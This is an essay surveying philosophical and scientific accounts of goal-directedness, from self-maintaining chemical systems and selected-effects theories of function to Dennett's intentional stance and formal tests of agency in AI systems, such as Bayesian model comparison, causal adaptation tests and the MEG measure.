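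### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon offers a rival model, which García-Valdecasas defends. It starts from the idea that self-organising processes tend to destroy the conditions they depend on, as a candle flame burns up its wax. García-Valdecasas treats this as a general principle that such processes produce entropy (roughly, disorder) as fast as they can. Scientists dispute how general that principle is, but the model depends only on the weaker claim that a self-organising process left to itself soon comes to an end. Something with an interest in continuing would have to restrain that tendency.

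In *Incomplete Nature* (2012), Deacon describes a hypothetical system called an autogen, which links two self-organising processes. In one, two kinds of catalyst molecule each speed up the formation of the other, so both multiply until they drift apart or use up their ingredients. In the other, molecules join into a closed shell, like the coat of a virus, until there are none left nearby. The first process produces shell molecules as a by-product, so shells tend to form where the catalysts are concentrated and to enclose some of them. This stops the reactions but keeps the catalysts together. If the shell later breaks open where ingredients are available, the reactions restart and produce more shell molecules, which form a new shell. If the catalysts scatter into two groups, two autogens may form.

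Each process stops the other from running to exhaustion and provides conditions that the other needs. García-Valdecasas believes that such a system has a beneficiary, because its work preserves its own ability to do such work. The autogen model also accounts for reproduction more simply than the appeal to lineages, since the same process repairs one autogen or produces two.

The autogen model is less of a rival to closure than its supporters suggest. The catalysts constrain the reactions that make the shell, and the shell constrains the movement of the catalysts, so the two appear to form a very small closed set. An intact autogen is also inactive, like a dormant spore. It doesn't look for ingredients or respond to danger, so it lacks the regulation that Bich requires. And it is no clearer why preservation should be good for an autogen than why it should be good for a cell.

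### Whether the loop has to be chemical

The definition of a constraint mentions structures, processes and time scales, but not chemistry. Mossio and Bich expect that in practice only complex chemical systems could achieve closure, and that any that did would be alive or nearly so. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that animals have a second self-maintaining organisation, made up of habits.

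Repeating a movement strengthens the nerve connections and muscles behind it, which makes it easier to repeat. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to a parasite, because it keeps itself going without being part of anything larger. In a web of habits, however, each relies on others. Reaching for a fridge handle, for example, relies on the legs to hold the body up. The web lasts only as long as its habits support one another, and Barandiaran and Rama take its continuation to be the most general goal of behaviour. This could explain why someone goes to great trouble to have ginger ale in a favourite glass, which has little to do with staying alive.

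They treat more specific goals as temporary constraints on which habits are active. Researchers often model a goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends to settle into. Barandiaran and Rama point out that a system's settling into a state isn't enough to make it a goal. If it were, the system could never fail, and every animal's ultimate goal would be to die.

They therefore add three requirements. The behaviour has to start in relation to the goal, so someone who happens to find a 50-euro note while walking was not walking in order to find it. The agent must also be able to correct for disturbances or find another way when something blocks its path. Finally, what the agent does at the end must depend on whether it reached the goal. It moves on to something else after succeeding, and after failing it tries again, changes its method, or gives up and turns to another goal. A broken washing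 machine that endlessly repeats the same cycle does not meet this last requirement.

Their main example is the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant often reaches for A again. Infants make the error more often after more trials at A, and older infants make it only after longer delays (about five seconds at 10 months, compared with three at 8 months). The error usually disappears around 12 months.

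Barandiaran and Rama, following the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, explain the error as a conflict between two tendencies. The memory of earlier movements draws the infant toward A, and the short-term memory of seeing the toy hidden toward B. Infants do better if they sit for the earlier trials and stand for the trials at B, which fits this explanation because standing disrupts the practised movement. They also make few errors when they only have to look toward the toy. Reaching for A counts as an error by the infant's own standard, because the infant is trying to get the toy and a habit is interfering.

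These experiments support the claim that habits can conflict with a goal, but they don't show that the goal comes from a self-maintaining web of habits. The infant's web of habits would persist without the toy. The evidence on the third requirement is also limited. Barandiaran and Rama found little published research on what infants do immediately after reaching for the wrong place, and they rely on psychologists' informal reports that some infants then search at B.

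Barandiaran and Rama argue that artefacts have no purposes of their own because designers and users assign their purposes. Their account of habits does not establish this. It requires habits to persist through repetition and to depend on one another, forming a web. In animals, nerve and muscle cells make this possible, and those cells need a metabolism to stay alive. But metabolism can support the web without being the source of its goals. If another material could support the same kind of web, their account would give no clear reason to deny that this web had goals too.

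## The view that goals come from a history of selection

An account based on self-maintenance has trouble explaining a spawning salmon's ovaries, because growing them helps to kill the fish. Salmon have ovaries because their ancestors' ovaries produced eggs, some of which became the next generation. According to the selected-effects theory, this evolutionary history gives the ovaries the function of producing eggs. The theory is mainly about the functions of parts, so its defenders need a further argument to attribute goals to a whole animal.

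### Zebra stripes and biting flies

Larry Wright, who gave the example of the plankton, proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts, for example, because hearts pump blood. The leak in Boorse's gas hose was a counterexample, because it persists due to its effects but has no function. In the 1980s the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander narrowed the definition, so that a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect for which natural selection retained traits of that kind in the past. The leak has no selected effect because it does not descend from earlier leaks that did better than their rivals.

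Zebra stripes are a standard example. The biologist Tim Caro and colleagues argued in 2014 that the stripes deter biting flies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of an ancestral population had stripes, that foals always took after their parents, and that striped animals left 5% more foals because flies bit them less. The ratio of striped to plain animals would then grow by 5% each generation, rising from 1:99 to 99:1 in about 190 generations. A biologist could explain why zebras now have stripes by saying that stripes deter flies, without supposing that an effect came before its cause, because the stripes that deterred flies during this spread belonged to earlier zebras.

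The theory also distinguishes functions from accidental benefits. Garson (2016) points out in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that zebra stripes entertain people on safari, but did not evolve for that reason. A claim about function is therefore a claim about the past, and it can be wrong. If stripes spread because they confused lions, then confusing lions is their function, even if they also keep flies away.

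### Malfunction

Millikan and Neander both defended the theory by pointing to malfunction. If a zebra's stripes are so blurred that flies land on it freely, its coat still has the function of deterring flies, because function depends on what its ancestors' coats did. The coat is therefore malfunctioning. A broken arm also keeps its function while it is unable to perform it. Malfunction is harder to explain if a part's function is what it contributes now, since a broken part may contribute nothing.

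Garson calls this standard "normative" in a thin sense that has nothing to do with values. The theory does not need to show that survival is good for the zebra, so it avoids the doubtful step in Jonas's argument and in the organisational account. But this also means that the standard depends only on what ancestral coats did, and it isn't obvious why that should matter from the zebra's point of view.

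A common objection to the selected-effects theory is that William Harvey discovered the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, say that the theory makes Harvey merely lucky, since he knew nothing about selection. But people could identify water before they knew that it was H₂O, and Garson suggests reading the theory as the same kind of definition as "water is H₂O".

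### Why a mule's heart has a function

On this view, a thing has functions if it descends from things that reproduced under selection, whether or not it can reproduce. A mule's heart has the function of pumping blood because the mule inherited it from horses and donkeys, whose ancestors left more offspring when their hearts pumped well. A mule's ovaries also have a function, which they almost never perform, so its sterility is a malfunction. The criterion doesn't require being alive, and programs that copy themselves with errors and compete might meet it.

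Explaining a trait's function by past selection requires a time limit, because ostriches inherited wings from ancestors that flew, and some cavefish inherited eyes from ancestors that could see. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore counts an effect as a trait's function only if selection has recently maintained the trait for that effect. Paul Griffiths defines the recent period more exactly, as one long enough for a useless trait to have begun to degenerate. On this definition, an ostrich's wings no longer have the function of flight, but they can have the functions of balance and display.

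New traits are a harder problem for this view. Suppose a mutation enables a bacterium to swim toward a sugar that none of its ancestors could detect. Swimming toward this sugar has no function in the first cell, because selection has not yet favoured it, but exactly the same behaviour may have a function in the cell's distant descendants.

### When a whole organism has a goal

Evolutionary biologists often describe an organism as pursuing the goal of survival and reproduction. Okasha argues that this makes sense only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal. Each trait can have a function even without this unity.

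Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, for example, carry an X chromosome whose genes stop them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. The genes spread because all the remaining sperm carry that X, but the fly produces far fewer sperm. The fly's mating behaviour promotes its own reproduction, while this trait promotes the chromosome's at the fly's expense. A biologist who assumed that all the fly's traits served one goal would not understand how it makes sperm.

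A parasite can cause a similar conflict. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which must happen for the fluke to complete its life cycle. The ant otherwise forages as usual, as if it had two incompatible goals.

Okasha also describes a hypothetical mouse gene that makes a mother kill any pups that don't carry it. Such a gene could spread, but nobody could explain the killing as the mouse's way of leaving more offspring.

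Conflicts like these are usually limited, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. For example, sperm and eggs are normally made in a way that gives both chromosomes of a pair the same chance of being passed on. Most organisms are therefore unified enough for biologists to treat them as agents with one goal. But in many cases, such as the rats that kill their malformed young, Okasha regards this as a useful metaphor, in which the "goal" is just the evolutionary function of the behaviour.

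This treatment fits the salmon well. Migrating, spawning and then dying could all have helped its ancestors reproduce, so dying after spawning is not a failure. However, an organism's unity of purpose shows only that we can accurately describe it as if it had a single goal, not that a history of selection gives it a goal in any stronger sense.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by pure chance produced an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks, talks and goes to the fridge when he is thirsty. But he has no ancestors, so his heart has no selected effect, and he has never learned anything. If goals also depend on history, he isn't trying to get a drink.

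A defender can reply that the theory concerns functions in actual organisms, and that our intuitions about impossible creatures are poor evidence about those. This reply is reasonable for Swampman's heart but less convincing for his goals, because he will walk around a chair that is in his way, look in the cupboard if the fridge is empty, and stop eating when he is full. The problem also arises in ordinary cases. The mutant bacterium swims toward sugar as effectively as its descendants will, and it seems odd that only the descendants could be aiming at the sugar.

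Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent. On Butlin's theory, learning can provide the necessary history, so Swampman could presumably become an agent fairly soon by learning from the results of his actions. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but Swampman's first trip to the fridge would still have no goal.

### Whether functions are causes or effects

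García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that the theory is wrong to base functions on a history of selection. In their view, a function is work that helps to maintain an organism, and selection only preserves traits that already do such work.

Two of their criticisms apply to what they call "bare" versions of the theory, which attribute a function to any inherited trait. Animals inherit the heart's red colour along with its ability to pump. People inherit variations in ear shape that don't affect hearing, and wisdom teeth that come through misaligned or get stuck in about a quarter of people. A bare version cannot distinguish these from functional traits. Stronger versions can, because they require selection *for* the effect. Red hearts spread because they pumped, and hearts of another colour would have spread too if they had pumped equally well.

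García-Valdecasas and Deacon answer that any such difference in fitness presupposes a benefit, so the benefit must determine the function. The sperm-killing chromosome is evidence against this, at least if the benefit has to go to the organism. The chromosome spread because it kills sperm, and the fly is worse off for it. Saying that the chromosome itself benefits seems to add nothing to the fact that it spread.

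Their other criticisms apply to every version. They argue that natural selection does no physical work and acts only like a sieve, while organisms spend the energy needed to stay alive and to produce more offspring than will survive. They conclude that appealing to selection assumes functions instead of explaining them. They also see a vicious regress, because if today's hearts get their function from what earlier hearts did, and those from hearts earlier still, the theory never explains where the function came from.

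The regress stops if the earliest effects didn't have to be functions. The first simple heart moved fluid around a body, which helped its owner reproduce. Moving fluid was not yet its function, but it became the function of the hearts that descended from it. Selection also doesn't have to do physical work to explain a trait. A sieve explains why the sand beneath it is fine, even though it doesn't push any grains through. Similarly, selection can explain why animals have hearts, while physiologists explain how those hearts pump.

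García-Valdecasas and Deacon instead identify functions by the work an organism does at each moment against its tendency to break down. For example, a mammal's metabolism produces heat to replace what its skin loses. They compare this to a projectile's velocity at an instant, which physicists can calculate even though the projectile covers no distance in that instant. But a heart that has stopped is doing no work, so it is unclear why pumping should still be its function. They are right, though, that selection could not have begun until something existed that could persist and reproduce.

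### Selection without reproduction

Some selection takes place within a single lifetime. A hungry animal in a box may run, jump and pull a lever, and then pull the lever more often because that brings food. The immune system makes a vast range of antibodies and multiplies the ones that fit an invader. Several selected-effects theorists accept that such processes create new functions, on the grounds that something gets copied. Garson thinks copying is unnecessary. In his generalised theory, a trait's function is the activity that helped it reproduce more or last longer than its alternatives in a population.

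Garson's main example is synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which can survive or disappear but do not reproduce. In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported experiments on kittens that had one eye covered from birth. Over the next few months, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and they did not recover when the cover came off. Lack of use cannot be the whole explanation, because when both eyes were covered, as many cells responded to both eyes as before. The active synapses apparently displaced the inactive ones. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses acquired the function of carrying visual information, because doing so preserved them.

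If outlasting other things is enough to give something a function, hard rocks on a beach seem to have one, because they outlast soft rocks. Garson replies that scattered rocks aren't a population, since one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson answers with a measure called linkage, the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one have 18 pairs in contact out of 45, which gives a linkage of 0.4. In a newborn rat, by contrast, several nerve cells compete for each muscle fibre and only one keeps its connection, so the linkage is close to 1.

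But three rocks that all touch one another also have a linkage of 1. Requiring a larger group would not help, because only a few nerve cells compete for each muscle fibre. Nicholas Shea, another philosopher, has a simpler solution. He names natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions because both produce complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes, whereas the grinding of rocks does not.

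### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske argued that learning can turn behaviour into action, by which he meant behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. A state of its visual system already occurs when red pellets are in view. Through learning, this state comes to cause pecking, partly because it is correlated with red pellets. Dretske concluded that the state now represents the pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

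A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer set up that connection. Evolution set up a similar one in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Neither the thermostat nor the plant learned its response, so neither acts in Dretske's sense. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should make this difference when evolution and design can set up the same connection. Butlin suggests that learning makes a system less dependent on its designer's knowledge, but he admits that the learning requirement needs more defence.

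### Why reinforcement learning might produce goals

Butlin's own objection to Dretske's theory is that it counts programs that only classify images as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. Suppose the network is given a picture of a panda and assigns "panda" a probability of 0.2. The target is 1, so the training procedure adjusts the network's connections slightly to reduce the error, and "panda" might get 0.3 next time. After enough examples, an internal pattern correlated with pandas causes the answer "panda", which satisfies Dretske's conditions. But the answer has no effect on which image comes next, so the network cannot learn to give one answer in order to make a later one possible.

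In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer, and its outputs affect what it faces next. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it changes the estimate by a fraction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

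Suppose a program starts in a corridor. It can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door for no points. Behind the door is a chest worth 10 points, and taking it also ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, the fraction be one half, and every estimate start at zero.

1. In the first game the program takes the coin, and the estimate for the coin rises to 0.5.
2. In the second it opens the door and takes the chest. The estimate for the chest rises to 5, but the estimate for the door stays at zero, because the program had no information about the chest when it opened the door.
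3. In the third it opens the door again. The correction is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25.

The program now chooses the door over the coin, although opening the door has never earned a point. With more practice, the estimates approach 9 for the door and 1 for the coin. The program opens the door because doing so led to the chest.

Butlin argues that a system is an agent with a goal when it produces its outputs because it has learned from how such outputs contribute to reward over a whole episode. The goal belongs to the whole system because the whole system produces the sequence of actions. On this view, AlexNet has the function of classifying images but, like a heart, has no goal. Whether it has even that function depends on the version of the selection theory. Garson denies that strengthening connections creates functions where nothing competes, and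 AlexNet's training adjusts connections without obviously making them compete.

An engineer could use supervised learning to train a second program to mimic the first, using the pairs "corridor, open the door" and "room, take the chest". If both programs then stop learning, they behave identically, but Butlin holds that only the first is an agent, because of their different histories. This difference does explain something, since the chest's value shaped the first program's learning directly and affected the second's only through the examples the engineer chose. But nobody could discover the difference by watching the finished programs, so the account faces the same problem here as it does with Swampman.

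The account also excludes bacteria, since *E. coli* does not learn its chemotaxis in this way. But natural selection acted on the combined effect of its ancestors' runs and tumbles on reproduction, much as some reinforcement-learning methods wait until an episode ends and use the total reward. If such a method can give a program a goal, it is not clear why natural selection couldn't give one to a bacterium.

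Butlin argues that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs don't affect their later inputs during training. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rates whole responses, seems to remove this obstacle.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary point of reference. It uses the fact that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, since every choice is then equally good. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers goals from behaviour alone. A historical account has a better answer, because the reward that changed the estimates of the program in the corridor was in fact 10 for the chest, not zero.

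### Where rewards come from

In a program like this one, an engineer chooses the reward. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, ask where an animal's rewards come from, and use the question to rethink reinforcement learning in evolutionary terms. The philosopher John Basl argues that if selection gives mindless organisms ends of their own, artefacts have an equally good claim to having such ends.

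Hamidi and Deacon start from a 2024 paper by David Abel and colleagues, which criticised the field for treating learning as a search that ends with the best solution, for reducing all goals to a single number, and for lacking a theory of the agent. In place of such a search, they recommend programs that look for novelty and keep any variant that meets a minimum standard, as evolution keeps many different ways of surviving. They also draw on theories that patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete within a lifetime. If some of those patterns specified rewards, selection could give an animal new goals during its own life. The mechanisms are still hypothetical.

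They object to a single number because organisms often have to stay within limits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that foraging for a day brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, that hiding brings neither, and that the animal must keep its average daily risk at or below 1%. The best plan is to forage on a random half of the days, for an average of 5 units a day. No single reward that combines food and risk can make this plan better than all the others. Foraging every day is better if the food outweighs the risk, hiding every day is better if the risk outweighs the food, and every mixture is equally good if they balance exactly. This suggests that homeostasis, with its several limits, is a better model for some biological goals than maximising a score.

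In homeostatic theories of motivation, returning internal conditions to their normal ranges is rewarding, and evolution set those ranges. But Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution can't explain agency by itself, because evolution needs organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. They conclude that a theory of agency has to begin with bodies that use energy to avoid breaking down. This is a plausible account of how the first agents arose, but it doesn't show that everything with goals must have such a body. The program in the corridor runs on electricity that someone else supplies, and it still learned to open the door because of the chest.

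## The view that a goal is whatever explains behaviour best

On the last of the five views, Swampman has a goal when he walks to the fridge, because attributing one is the best way to explain and predict what he does. It doesn't matter whether a thing is alive, maintains itself or has ancestors. Metabolism and homeostasis are at most signs that explaining a thing's behaviour by its goals is likely to work.

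### Kant on judging organisms

Kant made an early, related claim that purpose in nature is only a way of judging organisms. Gambarotto and Nahas explain that he recognised two kinds of cause, blind physical causes and the intentions of a rational agent. Someone who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of an apparently deserted island will conclude that a person drew it, because wind and waves would hardly ever produce such a figure. A bird, with its hollow bones and its wings placed for flight, seems just as unlikely to result from blind causes. But birds grow and reproduce without a craftsman, and Kant did not think natural science could appeal to God as one.

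Kant therefore treated purpose as a "regulative" principle, which guides research without explaining anything. A naturalist who assumes that a bird's hollow bones serve a purpose will investigate how weight affects flight, and any explanation she finds will be mechanical. Kant thought that people could not study organisms without assuming purpose. He called it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass without appealing to design.

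Many philosophers of biology think that Darwin was that Newton, and that talk of purpose is now a convenient shorthand for natural selection. Kertész (2023), in *On the Status of Teleological Discourse*, regards both this position and Kant's as forms of fictionalism, the view that such talk is useful but not literally true. He objects that Kant's physics did not allow for processes that help to cause themselves, which scientists now model routinely. This removes one of Kant's reasons for his position, but a scientist can accept that an organism maintains itself in a loop and still doubt, as Maturana did, that the loop has a goal.

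### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett agreed with Kant that attributing goals is a strategy people use, but he drew a less sceptical conclusion. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (Dennett's "physical stance"). Someone who knew the program could instead predict the move by assuming that the program runs as its programmers intended (the "design stance"). In practice, the player asks which move would be best for an opponent that knows the position and wants to win.

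This is the intentional stance. The predictor treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have those beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. For Kant, by contrast, the naturalist only judges the bird as if it had a purpose.

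Dennett argued that a lectern doesn't qualify as having goals, because saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the best way to do so gives no predictions that we didn't already have. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes a similar point about a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. At the other extreme is the network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Although the network only reacts to the current position, a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

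This view avoids several problems with rival views. People can have the goal of finding the Holy Grail, because attributing that goal can predict what they do even if the Grail doesn't exist. The first bacterium to swim toward a new sugar can have the same goal as its descendants. The water cycle probably has no goal, since "water flows downhill" is as short as "water is trying to reach the sea" and predicts more, including that some water ends up in hollows.

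### How people attribute purposes

People readily attribute goals. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others all described the shapes as living things, usually people, and 19 told a connected story.

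Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to interpret the movements as the actions of people. Their answers largely agreed. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection, and half explained the fight as two men competing for a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film in reverse. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The agreement in the second group therefore came from the particular movements, along with the questions, and not just from a general habit of seeing moving shapes as people.

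Later experiments support this. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* describes a standard test in which people watch 12 animations of two triangles. Their use of words for intentions depends on whether the triangles drift at random or act together. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that animations of 13 to 23 seconds can convey social plots other than a fight.

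Heider and Simmel used words such as "chases" in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to understand. Dennett had this kind of advantage in mind. Yet the shapes were pieces of cardboard that the experimenters moved by hand between exposures, and the cardboard was not chasing anything. A defender of the view can reply that the explanation in terms of goals works only for the film as it stands, because the triangle would not have tried to get loose if someone had glued it down.

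People also attribute purposes to things that don't move. *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments* (Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, 2018) reviews studies by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen in which children said that rocks are pointy to stop animals from sitting on them. College-educated adults endorsed statements such as that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life, and did so more often under time pressure. Professional physicists showed the same tendency.

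In an earlier experiment, Rose told people about a rock whose function was to provide minerals for micro-organisms. The rock was only dented in some versions and pulverised in others. Whether people thought the rock still existed depended on whether it went on feeding the micro-organisms, and the amount of damage made no detectable difference.

Rose and colleagues then ran four studies to find out whether people judge that an object still exists by its purpose or by whether it has changed for the better. They recruited 250 people for each study and kept the 754 in total who passed comprehension questions. Each participant read one of four versions of a story, in which the object kept or lost its purpose and became morally or practically better or worse. For example, a hedge trimmer got new parts and went on trimming hedges, or became part of a sculpture celebrating either diversity or racism.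 Participants rated whether the original object still existed on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes).

The trimmer scored 4.68 on average when it kept its purpose and 3.45 when it lost it, while whether it improved or deteriorated made almost no difference (3.95 against 4.09). For a German educational institute in the Nazi period, keeping its purpose raised the score from 2.62 to 3.79, but changing for the better raised it more, from 2.39 to 4.11. Rose and colleagues also used an algorithm that infers causes from correlations. In all four studies, it identified people's ratings of whether the change fitted the object's "true purpose" as the only direct cause of their answers about survival. The algorithm's result is weaker evidence than the differences between groups. The studies also concern whether an object with a purpose survives, not whether it has a goal of its own.

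Two of the three researchers behind the study regard such intuitions as superstition that philosophers should ignore. *In defense of teleological intuitions* (Kertész and Kodaj, 2023) replies on philosophical grounds that the intuitions could be correct, at least for organisms, because organisms really do have the self-maintaining organisation that purposes require. Kertész and Kodaj think the same theory could be extended to social groups and artefacts. Kertész adds that evolution plausibly gave people these intuitions to detect self-maintaining systems, and made the intuitions oversensitive because failing to recognise a bear is much more dangerous than mistaking a boulder for one.

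The point about errors is good, because a detector with many false alarms can still detect something real. But the experiments suggest that people are detecting a kind of movement. Kertész himself notes that infants attribute goals to rectangles that behave in a sufficiently varied way, and a rectangle gives no sign of maintaining itself. Ancestors avoiding predators also needed to know where the predators were heading, not whether the predators' parts maintained one another. This fits Dennett's view at least as well. Because people attribute goals so easily, his view also needs a standard for when doing so is justified.

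### A Bayesian test for agents

Probability theory offers one such standard. Suppose a robot can move either toward or away from a lamp, and all ten of its moves are toward it. A device that moved at random would do this with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A light-seeking agent that makes the right move 90% of the time would do it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If an observer initially thought the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.001), or about 0.997, that the robot is a light-seeking agent.

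Random movement is a weak alternative, though. A device with the rule "move toward the brighter side", which also fails 10% of the time, fits the ten moves as well as an agent does. If this device is the only alternative, the probability of an agent is back to 0.5. If the observer considers both devices and divides the initial probability of a device equally between them, the probability of an agent is about two-thirds. The answer depends on which devices the observer thinks of, and more moves of the same kind will never distinguish the agent from the device with the rule.

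A different experiment can distinguish the agent from the simple device. The observer could put a wall in front of the lamp, so that the robot has to take three steps away from the light to get around it. If the agent would take each step with probability 0.9 and the simple device with probability 0.1, the agent is 729 times as likely to take all three. A device with more rules could get around the wall too, but it might need another rule for each new obstacle, while the agent's goal would stay the same.

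Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They define a device by a rule that assigns outputs to inputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently in its environment. The test gives both categories an initial probability of one half. It then averages the likelihood of the observed behaviour over many possible devices (M_d) and over agents with many possible goals (M_g), and calculates

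P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which still allowed more than 10¹⁴ different sets of rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of the likelihood, so a lower score means a better explanation.

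| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Slow route to a balloon (66 steps instead of 36) | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, but only slightly |

The direct route to the balloon favours the explanation that the system is an agent by about 900 to 1. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" is enough to explain what the wall-follower does, although an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls.

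On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The device score was 64.5. Assuming that an agent keeps the same goal throughout gave an agent score of 92.1, and the device explanation won easily. Allowing agents to change goals occasionally lowered the agent score to 30.3, and the agent explanation won just as easily. The path was the same in both cases, so changing the assumption about agents was enough to reverse the result.

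Another problem is how the test should account for computation. A sufficiently general class of devices includes programs that take a goal and work out how to reach it, so any agent can be described as a device with limited added complexity. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem. But if the test penalises devices for every calculation and doesn't penalise agents for planning, nearly everything starts to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest an additional penalty on goals to compensate. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tested their method only in small grid worlds, where these choices are much easier to manage.

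### Whether behaviour would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test of this kind depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but nobody thinks it is trying to. The Bayesian test also works poorly for very simple decisions, such as a single choice between two options, because no description in terms of a goal can be much shorter than the choice itself.

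They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition because it would not grow to fit a wider pipe. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse chooses a direction, but because the floor is icy, it reaches the side it chose with probability only 0.75.

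If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the opposite side three times out of four, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right. If the experimenter moves the cheese instead, the mouse will also adapt. A researcher can make such changes one at a time to find out which outcomes the mouse's choices depend on, and so what its goal is.

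Heider and Simmel's triangle has no goal of its own under this test. If its movements had different effects, the cardboard would still move the same way unless the experimenters decided to move it differently. They are the ones who would adapt, so any goal belongs to them or to the whole arrangement that includes them.

Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that a thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. If the heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known the heater would do this. The same reasoning usually applies to a program trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. The program that learned to open a door because of the chest behind it would still open the door if someone emptied the chest. Butlin holds that training made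 this program an agent, but under the causal test the agent is the training process.

Researchers can run the experiments this test requires, but the result depends on how much they count as part of the system and how long they give it to adapt. If a sugar became poisonous, a single *E. coli* cell would probably keep swimming toward it, but selection could change the response over many generations. The test would then count the evolving population, not the cell, as the agent. That seems to attribute the goal to the wrong thing, since the cell is what swims toward the sugar. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this causal definition but also requires that a system represent how its actions relate to their outcomes. This requirement excludes the population, but it also excludes any cell that lacks such a representation.

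### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Neither test measures how strongly a system is directed at a goal. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two ways of predicting a system's choices, one that uses a goal and one that treats every option as equally likely. For a single choice among n options, it is

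MEG = max_β E[log₂ p_β(choice) − log₂(1/n)].

Here p_β is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to the system's choice, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The prediction makes each option's probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is how well the option serves the goal. The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal, and the measure uses the value of β that predicts best. "Maximum entropy" means that the prediction assumes no pattern in the choices beyond what that degree of success at the goal requires.

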